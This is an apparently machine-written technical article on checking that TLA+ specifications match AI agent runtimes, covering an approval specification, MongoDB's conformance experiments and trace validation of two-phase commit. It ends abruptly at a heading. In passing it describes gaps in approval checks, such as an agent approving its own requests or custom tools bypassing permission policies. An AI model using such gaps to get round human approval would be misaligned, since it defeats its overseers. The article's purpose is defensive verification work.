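# Checking that a formal specification still matches the agent runtime it describes

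## Specifications, agent runtimes and how the two come apart

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model issues tool calls, which are requests to take actions such as reading a file, running a command or sending a payment. The agent runtime is the ordinary program code that carries out these calls, requests approval from people when it is required, keeps sessions separate and restricts what running programs can do.

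A formal specification is a mathematical description of the states a system may be in and the steps it may take. Engineers write specifications for databases and cloud services, where many processes run at once and a rare ordering of events can lose data. They then use a proof or a checking program to show that the system, as described, never reaches a bad state. Parts of an agent runtime can be specified and checked in the same way. The proof or program examines only the specification, so its result applies to the running system only while the code matches it.

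### What an agent runtime does, and what a specification can cover

Many engineers call most of this software the "harness". United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses the word for the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps state and resumes work. Vendors divide this software into parts differently. In OpenAI's *Architecture*, the harness runs the loop between model and tools and maintains the session, while commands execute in a separate environment, which may be a remote sandbox or a laptop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* divides a hosted service into a session (an append-only log of everything that happened), a harness (the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls) and a sandbox where code runs. "Agent runtime" here covers all of these parts and the permission checks between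 them, but not the model.

The model is the hard part to specify, because nobody can write down in advance which tool call it will propose. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, describe agent systems as combining probabilistic reasoning with deterministic external effects, and the usual way to specify such a mixture is to treat the reasoning as arbitrary input. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) does this with an "agentic machine", which has a set of states and two deterministic functions. One turns the current state into a prompt, and the other turns the state and the model's reply into the next state. The paper's results hold whether the model is deterministic or random. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a small trusted kernel to limit and record what agents do, does the same for security reasons, with a threat model in which the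 agent can produce any output.

When the specification treats the language model as external, much of what remains is bookkeeping that a state machine can describe well. For approvals, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out a fixed cycle. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a state that the application can store. Once the application approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes a similar cycle with an explicit guard, in which the service returns an error if a client sends a confirmation for a call that was not waiting for one. Permission settings decide whether a tool's calls run immediately, wait for a person or go to the server for evaluation. A running session keeps the tool configuration it started with, so a policy change affects only sessions that start later.

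An agent runtime can repeat an action when it resumes or retries a workflow. In LangGraph, a library for building agent workflows, a workflow is made of units of code called nodes, which can pause for approval. When the approval arrives, the runtime restarts the whole node, so any code before the pause runs again. LangChain, the company behind the library, also warns in its documentation that if a node fails after causing an outside effect but before finishing, a retry can repeat the effect. United Nations University lists repeated actions after interruption among the practical failures that shaped current runtimes. Whether one approval can lead to two executions is therefore a real and precise question about these systems. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes a version of it in a catalogue of properties that people want from agents, requiring that a confirmation token match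 an earlier request and that the agent not use it twice.

Two recent designs build the rule in. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) models the runtime as a Petri net, a formalism in which each step uses up some marks and produces others, and represents approvals as marks that actions use up. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation language whose core is written in the proof language Lean, consumes the approval before the tool runs. Its guarantee does not cover whether the reviewer judged correctly, because the monitor checks only that an approval exists and is consumed. The same limit applies to automated judgement. Under Anthropic's "auto" policy, the server itself decides whether to run a call, deny it or ask a person. A specification can treat that decision as a free choice among three outcomes and still establish what must follow from each.

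Approvals are relatively easy to specify, though. Barke and Murali think languages such as TLA+ work well for permission tokens and resource limits, but less well for loosely coordinated work. In their example, sub-agents refactor a code repository in varying orders, and it is hard to name a condition that should hold at every intermediate moment.

### States, steps and behaviours

TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's specification language for state machines. A state assigns a value to every variable, a step is a pair of successive states, and a behaviour is a sequence of states. Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+* describes a set of behaviours with two formulas: an initial condition, usually named `Init`, that gives the possible starting states, and a next-state relation, `Next`, that gives the possible steps. `Next` is normally a choice among several actions. An action is a formula about the states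 before and after a step, with a prime mark on the later values, so `x' = x + 1` is true of exactly those steps in which x grows by one. If an action leaves out a variable, that variable can take any value after the step. Programmers tend to assume it keeps its old value, but the specification's writer has to write "unchanged" explicitly.

An invariant is a condition that is true in every state of every behaviour. It is the most common kind of safety property, which is a claim that something bad never happens. Liveness properties, which claim that something good eventually happens, need extra conditions and are not used below.

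TLA+ specifications also allow steps that change nothing, called stuttering steps. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) describes an hour-and-minute clock with a formula that requires the minute to change at every step. If the clock also displays seconds, the minute stays the same in 59 steps out of 60, so the formula no longer holds, even though the clock still shows hours and minutes correctly. TLA+ avoids this problem by letting every step either satisfy `Next` or leave all the specification's variables unchanged, written `[Next]_vars`. Lamport's *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) adds that nobody can observe a step in which nothing happens, so a specification should have no way to forbid one.

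### A small specification of approvals

The following specification is a constructed example. `Calls` is a fixed set of tool calls. `pending` holds the calls that await a decision, and `approved` holds the approved calls that have not yet run. For each call c, `grants[c]` counts its approvals so far and `runs[c]` counts its executions.

```
vars == <<pending, approved, grants, runs>>

Init == /\ pending = {}
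        /\ approved = {}
        /\ grants = [c \in Calls |-> 0]
        /\ runs = [c \in Calls |-> 0]

Request(c) == /\ pending' = pending \cup {c}
              /\ UNCHANGED <<approved, grants, runs>>

Approve(c) == /\ c \in pending
              /\ pending' = pending \ {c}
              /\ approved' = approved \cup {c}
              /\ grants' = [grants EXCEPT ![c] = @ + 1]
              /\ UNCHANGED runs

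Run(c) == /\ c \in approved
          /\ approved' = approved \ {c}
          /\ runs' = [runs EXCEPT ![c] = @ + 1]
          /\ UNCHANGED <<pending, grants>>

Next == \E c \in Calls : Request(c) \/ Approve(c) \/ Run(c)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there is", and `[]` means "always". `Request(c)` adds c to `pending`. `Approve(c)` is possible only if c is pending; it moves c to `approved` and adds one to `grants[c]`. `Run(c)` is possible only if c is approved; it removes c from `approved` and adds one to `runs[c]`. The last line means that the first state satisfies `Init` and every step is a `Next` step or changes nothing.

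The property to prove is that no call runs more often than somebody approved it, or `runs[c] <= grants[c]`. The standard method is induction, which means showing that the condition holds at the start and that every allowed step preserves it. Induction fails on this condition alone because the condition allows a state in which c is in `approved` while both counters are zero. No behaviour of the specification reaches that state, but `Run(c)` would lead from it to one run and no grants, which violates the condition.

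A stronger condition also counts the unused approval. Let `u(c)` be 1 if c is in `approved` and 0 otherwise, and take as the invariant

`runs[c] + u(c) <= grants[c]`

Now the induction goes through:

- In the initial state all three quantities are 0.
- `Request(c)` changes only `pending`, which does not occur in the inequality.
- `Approve(c)` raises the right side by one. On the left, `u(c)` goes from 0 to 1, or stays at 1 if c already had an unused approval, so the left side rises by at most one.
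- `Run(c)` requires c to be in `approved`, so `u(c)` is 1 beforehand and 0 afterwards. `runs[c]` rises by one. The left side keeps its value, and so does the right.
- Steps that concern a different call, and steps that change nothing, leave all three quantities for c alone.

Since `u(c)` is never negative, `runs[c] <= grants[c]` holds in every reachable state. Lamport calls a condition that supports such an argument an inductive invariant. Strictly, the condition used here should also state that the counters are natural numbers and that the other two variables are sets of calls, because "uninteresting" omissions like these are a common source of program errors.

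The inequality can be strict. Suppose a user approves c, the agent requests c again before running it, and the user approves again. `grants[c]` is now 2, but a set holds c only once, so only one run can follow and the second approval has no effect. This is safe but possibly annoying, and a system that stored approvals in a list instead would behave differently.

Most engineers would run TLC, the TLA+ model checker, instead of writing the induction. TLC generates the reachable states and tests the property in each. The counters here can grow without end, so the check needs a bound. With at most three grants per call, one call has 26 reachable states and two calls have 676, which TLC would check in moments. If it finds no violation, none exists within those bounds. The result doesn't cover a fourth grant or a third call, whereas the inductive argument covers any number of either. For large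 specifications, people often have only the bounded result. It is still very useful, because the checker tries orderings of events that nobody thought to test.

A specification can also pass its checks because nothing ever happens in it, which is enough to satisfy most safety properties. Lamport thinks that most people, himself included, spend too little effort on ruling this out. His simple remedy is to check a property that ought to be false. Here that property could be that `runs[c]` is always 0, which TLC should refute with the behaviour request, approve, run. If it can't, `Run(c)` is unreachable, and the proof about approvals holds only because nothing ever runs.

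### What it means for a program to agree

Comparing a program's behaviours with those of the specification requires a state mapping, a rule for which program data corresponds to which specification variable. For instance, a runtime might keep its approvals in a database table with a status column and an expiry time, none of which appears in the specification. The mapping could then be that c is in `approved` exactly when its row has the status "approved" and has not expired. Under such a mapping, the program refines the specification if the specification allows all of the program's behaviours. The database company MongoDB (2025) writes this as set inclusion, with the implementation's behaviours inside the specification's. In TLA+, where the program and the specification are both formulas, the program's formula must imply the specification's. The specification has to allow stuttering because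 some of the runtime's steps, such as calling the model or writing to a log file, change none of the four variables.

Refinement requires the specification to allow everything the program does, but doesn't require the program to do everything the specification allows. A runtime that collects approvals and never executes anything therefore still refines the approval specification. If the program can also follow every behaviour of the specification, the two are bisimilar, which MongoDB considers nice to have but not always necessary.

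A full proof of refinement for production code is rare. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, call the job daunting, in part because ordinary programming languages give no explicit control over the grain of atomicity, meaning how much happens in one indivisible step. Some designs assume the result instead. *Right to History* lists as its first trust assumption that the kernel code correctly implements the protocol in the paper, and leaves machine-checked verification to future work. Conformance checking lies between proof and assumption, and covers any test of whether program and specification agree. Trace validation checks whether the recorded log of one run fits some behaviour that the specification allows; anyone with a log of requests, approvals and runs can replay it against the approval specification. Test generation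 turns the specification's behaviours into tests of the program. Both methods check only a sample of behaviours, so a log that fits is evidence only about the run it records.

### How the two come apart

When a specification doesn't match a program, it may have gone out of date, but often the two never matched. These cases need different remedies.

Spec drift in the narrow sense means that a specification once matched the runtime and a later change broke the match. Such changes are common in agent runtimes. Anthropic added context resets to a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. The next model did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed. Permission logic also changes. Anthropic tells developers that older event records lack the field that names the policy behind each decision, and that they should read such records as "always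 allow" or "always ask". This suggests that the "auto" policy did not exist when those records were written. Every theorem about a specification from that time would still be true, even though the specification would lack the step in which the server classifies a call as too risky and denies it without letting the client decide.

Other specifications are simpler than the code from the start. This is normal, since Lamport holds that no model describes a real system with complete accuracy and that each serves some purpose. The simplification does harm when it leaves out something that affects the property or the check. MongoDB's engineers knowingly wrote a specification in which an old leader steps down and a new one takes over in a single step, while the servers do this in two, and they could not match their logs to the specification. The approval specification has the same weakness, because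 `Run(c)` removes the approval and counts the execution at once. Suppose a real runtime starts the tool first and deletes the approval afterwards. If it crosses a crash between those steps, the approval survives and the tool runs again after the restart, so one approval has produced two runs. The specification has no state in the middle of `Run(c)`, so neither the induction nor TLC can find the fault. Removing the approval first, as *Agenra* does, means that a crash between the steps loses the user's approval but does not duplicate the run.

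A specification can also be too strict, forbidding things the program may reasonably do. Cirstea and colleagues compared a program for detecting when a distributed computation has finished with its published specification, and found that the program let a node send an ordinary message to itself, which the specification ruled out. Changing either one would fix the mismatch. The approval specification is more obviously too strict, because it has no action for rejecting a call. A runtime that drops a rejected call from `pending` violates the specification, so a conformance check would report an error in correct code. Adding a `Reject(c)` action fixes this, and the proof still holds because the inequality doesn't involve `pending`.

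A specification that is too permissive causes no false alarms, so nothing draws attention to the mismatch. Barke and Murali imagine a rule that an agent should read an email and then reply, unless the sender has a no-reply address. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies satisfies the rule, because the vocabulary contains no event for leaking. Similarly, the approval specification does not record who approves, so a runtime in which the agent approves its own requests conforms to it, and `runs[c] <= grants[c]` holds throughout.

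The program and the specification can both be correct while the state mapping between them is wrong. Suppose c stands for one exact command with its arguments, but the logging code records only the tool's name. Approval to delete one file then looks like approval to delete another, and a log that should fail will pass. A wrong mapping can also make a log fail when it should pass. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that lends its resource to a sub-agent, under the rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. The logging code may record the parent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, so the same run can produce a log that obeys the rule or one that breaks it. They conclude that the mapping should be treated as a formal object in its own right, which seems correct because the verdict can depend on it.

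The last kind of mismatch arises in deployment. Anthropic's early harness assumed that everything the model worked on sat in the same container, which failed when customers wanted to connect agents to their own private networks. For approvals, gaps in coverage are more worrying. Anthropic's permission policies do not apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's application under the customer's control. A team could verify the approval logic, confirm that the service follows it, and then deploy an agent whose most dangerous tool bypasses it. This matters most when the verification is meant to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A checked specification can be part of that evidence if it still matches the runtime in use and its assumptions match the stated setting.

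## MongoDB: one conformance check that failed and one that worked

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how three MongoDB engineers tested whether two of the company's products matched their TLA+ specifications. They tried trace validation on the database server and gave up after ten weeks. They also generated tests from a specification for a mobile product, and one engineer finished that work in a month.

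### The proposal behind the experiments

Both attempts followed "eXtreme Modelling", a method Gravell, Howard and colleagues proposed in *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation* (2011). A team writes several small models, each covering one aspect of the system, just before writing the code for that aspect. Models and code then change together. The team keeps testing one against the other, either by generating tests from the models or by checking execution logs against them.

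Gravell and colleagues offered this as speculation about how people might work in future. Their evidence came from two small web applications, a travel agent and a mortgage broker, that a university team of four built. Adding the logging was easy because the models and the code shared the same overall structure and names. The logs exposed errors in the models, errors in the logging code and three errors in the applications themselves. In the travel agent project, the names of operations and classes in the model and the code could diverge within a week or two, even though the team held formal meetings to compare them. The team did not try generating tests.

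### Checking the server's logs

MongoDB usually runs as a group of servers, often three, that hold copies of the same data. One server, the leader, accepts writes and appends them to its operation log, which the followers copy. A write is committed once a majority of the servers have it, and the commit point is the newest committed write. Every server has to track the commit point correctly even if leaders crash or the network splits, since a mistake could lose data that a client treats as safe.

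The engineers chose RaftMongo.tla, a 345-line specification of how servers learn the commit point. Each server has four variables: its role (leader or follower), the commit point it knows, its operation log, and its election term, a number that goes up whenever a server calls an election. Seven actions change these variables. TLC checks, among other properties, that the servers never undo a committed write.

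To compare a real run with this specification, the engineers found the places in the C++ code that correspond to the seven actions and made the server record its four values at each one. All the servers ran on one machine and so shared a clock. Each server waited for the clock's millisecond count to change before recording an event. The engineers could then merge the servers' logs into one sequence of events ordered by time.

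Each event described only one server, but a state in the specification describes all of them, so a Python script filled in the rest. It started from a known initial state and updated it with each event. For example, if server 1 was leader in term 1 and the next event recorded that server 2 had become leader in term 2, the script gave server 2 its new role and term, left the other servers' terms unchanged, and made server 1 a follower, on the assumption that there is never more than one leader. The script then wrote the sequence of states as a TLA+ module, and TLC checked whether RaftMongo.tla allowed each step.

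The team turned on tracing for 423 handwritten tests, and 120 of them failed because they were incompatible with tracing. They also traced a randomized test that cuts and restores network connections while clients write data. MongoDB's 2025 retrospective gives the number of handwritten tests as about 300 and reports that the traces never matched the specification. According to the more exact 2020 paper, the engineers ran only five handwritten tests and the randomized one through the checker, and one of the five passed.

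### Why the engineers stopped

Recording a consistent snapshot of a server took about a month of work. The server had to record each change after it happened but before any other server could see it. Otherwise the trace might show a follower copying a write before the leader made it. To keep the change hidden until it was recorded, the logging code needed several locks, which keep other threads away from the data.

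Threads must take locks in a fixed order, or two of them may wait for each other forever. In an example from Davis and colleagues, reading the operation log requires locks A, B and C in that order, but the code that makes a server the leader already holds A and C. Taking B at that point risks a deadlock, and releasing C first could make the new leader visible to another server too early. The engineers avoided both problems by reading a slightly old copy of the operation log, which the storage engine could supply without a lock. The specification happened to allow an old copy wherever they could not lock the current log.

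The traces then ran into differences between the specification and the server. Two of these caused the four failures among the handwritten tests:

- A server that has just joined the group spends some time copying data. The code counted such servers towards the majority, although their copies were not yet durable. The engineers knew about this flaw and had specified the correct behaviour, intending to fix the code later. In the randomized test TLC found the violation four steps in, which left more than 2,600 steps unchecked.
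- The specification treated the election term as one number that every server knows. Real servers learn a new term at different times.

The retrospective focuses more on the two-step change of leader, which the specification had simplified to one step. In the real system, two leaders can coexist briefly. The script's rule about followers was an attempt to hide this difference, and it never worked. For the checks they did run, the engineers avoided tests in which two leaders appeared.

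For each mismatch, the team could fix the code, change the specification, avoid the behaviour in tests, or edit the trace until it fitted. The last two options let the check continue but make it weaker. For example, a new server copies only recent entries of the operation log, while in the specification it copies all of them. The script filled in the missing entries, so a mistake in the script could have hidden a mistake in the server. Changing the specification was safer, but it meant adding or rewriting 252 of its 345 lines, which raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

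They had wanted to check every specification against every test whenever the code changed, but the work on the first specification could not be reused for others. For instance, a specification of the server's locking rules shares no variables with RaftMongo.tla, so it would have needed new logging and a new script. They estimated that each further specification would take nearly as much work as the first, and cancelled the project.

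The check did detect a real fault in the server, but it was already known. Davis and colleagues concluded that trace validation is practical only if people write the specification with it in mind. They would now model events that are easy to observe, such as messages, and include the code's known flaws in the specification until someone fixes them. They also suggest recording only the values that are easy to get and inferring the rest later, although people disagree about whether that would have made the experiment succeed.

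### Generating tests for the merge rules

The successful attempt concerned MongoDB Realm Sync, a now-discontinued product that let mobile apps edit data offline and merge the changes later. Suppose two clients start with the array {1, 2, 3}. One sets the third element to 4 while the other deletes the second element. The deletion moves the third element into second place, so the merge has to change the first client's edit to "set the second element to 4". Both clients then end with {1, 4}.

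Clients and server originally ran the same C++ code to resolve conflicts. When MongoDB rewrote the server in Go, the two versions had to resolve every conflict identically. The product had 19 kinds of operation, so it had 190 merge rules, one for each pair of kinds, including a kind paired with itself. Hirschhorn specified the 21 rules for the six array operations, which were the most complex and took up about 1,000 lines of C++.

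He wrote the specification by copying the C++ code and converting it to TLA+ by hand, which took about 40 hours over two weeks. TLC checked that clients with nothing left to merge all hold the same array, and this caught several copying mistakes. TLC also crashed when one client swapped two elements while another moved an element, because the merge rule called itself forever. The C++ code had the same bug, which years of use and extensive randomized testing had not revealed. The team deprecated the swap operation and left it out of the remaining tests.

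To keep the number of cases small, Hirschhorn limited the specification to three clients, each making one edit to a three-element array, and fixed the order in which they edit and merge. TLC then produced the complete graph of 30,184 states, which contains 4,913 behaviours from start to finish. Each client has 17 possible edits, because a three-element array allows three ways to set an element, four to insert one, six to move one, three to erase one and one to clear everything. Three clients therefore give 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 behaviours.

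A Go program turned each behaviour into a C++ unit test. The test makes the three edits, merges them, and compares both the transformed edits and the final array with the specification's. All the tests passed. The engineers also measured how many branches of the merge code different tests reached, including those of a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs:

| Tests | Branches reached, out of 86 |
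|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million fuzzer runs | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 (100%) |

The merge code was much easier to test than the server. It is a self-contained function with definite inputs and outputs, so a test can call it without controlling threads or taking snapshots. Hirschhorn had transcribed the specification from the code, so the two had the same structure and the state mapping was nearly trivial. The tests also helped against spec drift, because the team could regenerate them after any change to the specification and rerun them after any change to the code.

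### What a generated test cannot show

The results cover only the cases inside the bounds. The tests ran every branch at least once, but a fault might appear only with a longer array or two successive edits by the same client. Davis and colleagues conclude that, for well-formed inputs, the C++ and Go versions always agree on these operations. The tests support that conclusion only if larger cases introduce no new behavior.

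Agreement between the specification and the code also doesn't make the behaviour right. A specification copied from code inherits the code's mistakes, which then become the tests' expected results. The engineers found the endless recursion because it crashed TLC. A merge rule that produced the same wrong array for everyone would have passed both the model check and the tests. The engineers point out that rules which always emptied the array would satisfy their invariant.

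A more serious limit for an agent runtime is that generated tests follow only the steps the specification allows. A test generated from the approval specification might request a call, approve it and run it, but a runtime that also executes unapproved calls would pass. The merge function avoids this problem because each input has exactly one correct output, so confirming that output rules out all others. A tester of approvals also has to try forbidden steps, such as running the call before anyone has approved it.

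### Steering a distributed system

Davis and colleagues decided against generated tests for the database server because so much of its behaviour depends on timing. They would have had to add pauses and other controls to force the server through each behaviour, and they feared that this would change the server too much for the results to be meaningful. Other researchers have since built such controls.

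*Model Checking Guided Testing for Distributed Systems* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called Mocket. A developer marks the Java code that corresponds to each action and variable in a TLA+ specification. When a thread reaches a marked action, Mocket blocks it until that action is next in the test, then lets it run and compares the program's variables with the expected state. Mocket reports a wrong value, an action that never arrives, or an action still waiting when the test ends. The last can reveal some steps that the specification forbids.

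Wang and colleagues tested ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use for coordination, and two implementations of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across servers.

 

Wang and colleagues found nine bugs. Seven were in the implementations, three of them new and four already known, and two were in the published Raft specification. Mocket cannot determine whether the code or the specification is wrong, so a person has to investigate each mismatch. One new bug arose because a Raft implementation stored only the number of votes, while the specification keeps a set of voters. If the network delivered the same vote twice, the program counted it twice, and a server could become leader without a majority.

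Controlling a system this closely is slow. Mocket took 123 hours to run 44,361 tests on ZooKeeper. There were originally 342,770 paths to test, but when two steps led to the same state in either order, Mocket tested only one order. This can miss bugs, because steps whose order doesn't matter in the specification may still interfere with each other in faulty code.

*SandTable* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) controls a system without changing its code. It intercepts the program's calls to the operating system, which lets it decide when messages arrive, timeouts expire and servers crash. It first replays random behaviours of the specification on the real system, and developers correct the specification until about 30 minutes pass without a mismatch. TLC then searches the specification for violations, and SandTable replays each one to confirm that the real system has the bug. Searching the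 specification is far quicker than searching the code. One bug took 3.8 minutes to find instead of 257 hours.

Across eight systems, Tang and colleagues found 23 bugs, 18 of them new. Sixteen came from model checking, six from conformance checking and one from writing a specification. Tang's team deliberately specified each system as it is, including its flaws, whereas MongoDB's engineers had specified how new servers should behave. Their tool, SandTable, does not control the order in which threads run inside a server.

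Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, control ZooKeeper's threads by adding calls to its code that make each action wait for a central coordinator. The coordinator releases the actions in the order given by a behaviour of the specification. They found six severe bugs, and finding five of these required finer-grained atomicity than the existing specification had.

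When a ZooKeeper server accepts a new leader, the protocol requires it to update its epoch (a number that identifies the leader's term) and accept the leader's history in one indivisible step. The existing specification modeled it that way. The code updated the epoch first and left another thread to write the history to disk, so a crash in between could lose data. In one comparison, TLC ran for 24 hours on the existing specification without finding a violation. It found one in 11 seconds on a version that separated these steps and simplified leader election to save time.

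The mismatch came from performance optimizations that developers had made since 2017. Ouyang and colleagues checked four proposed fixes, and TLC found a violation in each within five minutes. Their own fix, which ZooKeeper has adopted, changed both the protocol and the code. The protocol no longer requires the server to save the history and update the epoch in a single step, but the server must save the history first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their conformance check can miss code behavior that the specification omits. Their only remedy for later drift is to rerun the check and update the specification whenever the code changes.

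Tests can also use a specification without forcing the program along a particular path. *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (Gulcan, Ozkan and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal model to measure how much of a system's behaviour the tests have covered, then uses that coverage to guide further testing.

MongoDB returned to generated tests in 2025, this time for its storage engine, WiredTiger. *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes how a modified version of TLC produces the full state graph for two keys and two transactions. A tool then picks paths that cover the graph and turns each into a sequence of calls to the storage engine. The calls alone control the program, so the tests need no scheduler. Generating and running 87,143 tests takes about 40 minutes, or roughly 36 tests per second, while Mocket needed about 10 seconds for each ZooKeeper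 test. The same method might suit an approval service, since requests and decisions reach it as calls from outside and a script can stand in for the agent's model. MongoDB gives no count of bugs found in WiredTiger, so its figures are better evidence that such tests are practical to run than that they catch many faults.

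## Two-phase commit: how a log is checked against a specification

MongoDB's engineers spent about a month learning how to record a consistent snapshot of a server, and later gave up on trace validation. In 2024, Cirstea and colleagues published a version of the method that needs no snapshots and tolerates gaps in the log. In *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools*, Kuppe traces the basic idea of trace validation to 2002, when Tasiran and colleagues used a formal specification to monitor simulations of a microprocessor's cache.

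Cirstea's team explains the method with two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases commit a shared transaction together or not at all. Each database has a resource manager, which does its part of the work and then sends a "Prepared" message to a central transaction manager. Once every resource manager is prepared, the transaction manager sends "Commit". It can also cancel the transaction by sending "Abort".

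### The specification and the program

The specification has four variables. `rmState` holds the state of each resource manager and `tmState` the state of the transaction manager. `tmPrepared` is the set of resource managers that the transaction manager knows to be prepared, and `msgs` is the set of all messages sent so far. Three actions matter here. They appear below with shortened message names and without the clauses that list unchanged variables:

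```
RMPrepare(r) ==     /\ rmState[r] = "working"
                    /\ rmState' = [rmState EXCEPT ![r] = "prepared"]
                    /\ msgs' = msgs \cup {Prepared(r)}

TMRcvPrepared(r) == /\ tmState = "init"
                    /\ Prepared(r) \in msgs
                    /\ tmPrepared' = tmPrepared \cup {r}

TMCommit ==         /\ tmState = "init"
                    /\ tmPrepared = RM
                    /\ tmState' = "done"
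                    /\ msgs' = msgs \cup {Commit}
```

`RM` is the set of all resource managers, so `TMCommit` is possible only when the transaction manager has received a message from all of them. TLC can check the specification's main invariant, `Consistent`, which holds when no resource manager has aborted while another has committed.

The Java program follows these actions closely, but it also has to handle lost messages. A resource manager that gets no reply in time sends "Prepared" again. The specification needs no extra action for this because no action removes anything from `msgs`, so resending a message changes nothing and is a stuttering step.

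### What the program records

Ordinary code has no marked atomic steps, so a person must decide which line completes each step of the specification. Cirstea and colleagues recommend logging where the program changes something that other processes can see, for example when it sends or receives a message, takes or releases a lock, or writes to stable storage.

In the two-phase commit example, a resource manager sets its own state to "prepared", writes a log entry and only then sends the message. If it sent the message before writing the entry, the transaction manager might log the receipt before the resource manager had logged the sending, and the combined log would show an effect before its cause.

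The logging library has two main calls. `notifyChange` records an update to one specification variable, and `log` writes all the updates since the last entry, with a timestamp and, optionally, the action's name and arguments. When resource manager rm-0 prepares, for example, the entry contains the updates "set `rmState` at rm-0 to prepared" and "add this message to `msgs`", and the action `RMPrepare` with its argument rm-0.

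Recording updates avoids the need for snapshots. No single process has the whole value of `rmState`, which covers every resource manager, or of `msgs`, which contains every message ever sent, but each process can record what it has just changed. At MongoDB, a Python script had to assemble the global state from such partial records. Here TLC assembles it by applying each update to the state it has reached so far.

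Each process writes its own log file, and a script merges the files by timestamp. Threads can share a clock in memory, programs on one machine can share one in a file, and programs on several machines can share one on a server. Programmers may leave any variable, action name or argument out of the log, for example because a value is very large or because the program handles it only in encrypted form.

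### From the log to a trace specification

TLC can't compare a log with a specification directly, so the programmer writes a third piece, the trace specification. It contains the original specification and one more variable, `l`, the number of the current log line. Slightly simplified, its main operator is:

```
IsEvent(e) == /\ l <= Len(Trace)
              /\ l' = l + 1
              /\ ("event" \in DOMAIN Trace[l]) => (Trace[l].event = e)
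              /\ UpdateVariables(Trace[l])

TracedCommit == IsEvent("TMCommit") /\ TMCommit
```

`IsEvent` requires that the log has a line left to read, compares the action's name with the one in that line if the line gives one, applies the logged updates, and advances to the next line. `TracedCommit` is the conjunction of `IsEvent` and the original `TMCommit`. Every other action is combined with `IsEvent` in the same way, and the trace specification's next-state relation is the disjunction of these combined actions.

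TLC evaluates such formulas from left to right, so it takes the new values from the log first and then tests whether the original action permits them. If the log leaves out a variable, the action supplies the value, and TLC tries each possible value if there are several. If the log omits an argument, such as which resource manager sent a message, TLC tries every resource manager.

The combined specification allows only behaviors that both the log and the original specification allow. Searching it means looking for a path through the original state graph that matches the log line by line.

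### What counts as a match

Let S be the set of finite behaviours that the specification allows. Let T be the set of behaviours that fit the log, with every possible value for anything the log leaves out. The log passes if S and T have at least one behaviour in common:

S ∩ T ≠ ∅

Refinement would instead require T ⊆ S, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour in T. This is too strong for an incomplete log. If the log omits `tmState`, T includes behaviours in which `tmState` changes arbitrarily at every step. No sensible specification allows those, so a correct program would fail the check. When the log records everything, T contains a single behaviour and the two conditions are equivalent.

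Under the weaker condition, a pass shows only that the specification allows some behavior consistent with the log, and that behavior may not be what happened. T also describes only one run, while full refinement covers every run the program could have.

Model checkers such as TLC normally look for violations, but testing this condition means finding a path to the end of the log, so Cirstea and colleagues considered several ways to formulate it. Requiring every path to reach the end is too strict, since a path that starts with a wrong guess about a missing value may end early without any fault in the program. For the same reason, TLC must not report dead ends as errors. Another option is to claim that no path reaches the end, which TLC refutes by printing a matching behaviour if there is one. But then a log that fails produces no useful output.

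Their solution is to compare two numbers after the search. Each matched line adds one step, and `l` only grows, so paths can't loop. A path that matches all n lines therefore contains n + 1 states. TLC already reports the depth of its search, counted in states, and the log passes if

depth − 1 = number of lines in the log

If the depth is smaller, TLC cannot show a single counterexample, because the failure concerns all paths. It can show a longest partial match, and the TLA+ debugger can stop there so a person can see which condition of which action failed.

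### A manager that counts messages

Suppose the programmer of the transaction manager simplifies it by counting "Prepared" messages instead of storing which resource managers are prepared. The program commits when the count equals the number of resource managers. If one of them sends its message twice, the program can commit before all of them are prepared.

Take two resource managers, rm-0 and rm-1. The first finishes its work and sends "Prepared". The reply is slow, so it sends the message again, while rm-1 is still working. A full log of the run looks like this:

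| Line | Logged action | Program's counter | `tmPrepared` in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `RMPrepare(rm-0)` | 0 | {} |
| 2 | `TMRcvPrepared(rm-0)` | 1 | {rm-0} |
| 3 | `TMRcvPrepared(rm-0)` | 2 | {rm-0} |
| 4 | `TMCommit` | 2 | no legal step |

Line 3 is legal because the message is still in `msgs` and adding rm-0 to the set again has no effect. Line 4 is illegal because `TMCommit` requires `tmPrepared` to contain both resource managers. TLC matches three lines and reaches a depth of four states, so the check fails because 4 − 1 is less than the log's four lines. The fix is to store the resource managers' identities instead of a count. Mocket exposed the same kind of mistake in a Raft implementation that counted votes. An agent runtime that requires two reviewers would repeat it if it counted approval messages and one reviewer's client resent an approval.

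The logging code has to record the sender of each message, even though the faulty program keeps only a count. If the logging code recorded only the counter, line 3 would look like progress.

Checking the invariant alone would have missed this fault. In this version of the protocol, only the transaction manager can abort, and it has already decided to commit, so no resource manager aborts and `Consistent` holds throughout the faulty run. The transaction may still commit without rm-1's part of the work. Trace validation compares every step with the specification, so it catches errors that nobody wrote a property for.

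### How much to log

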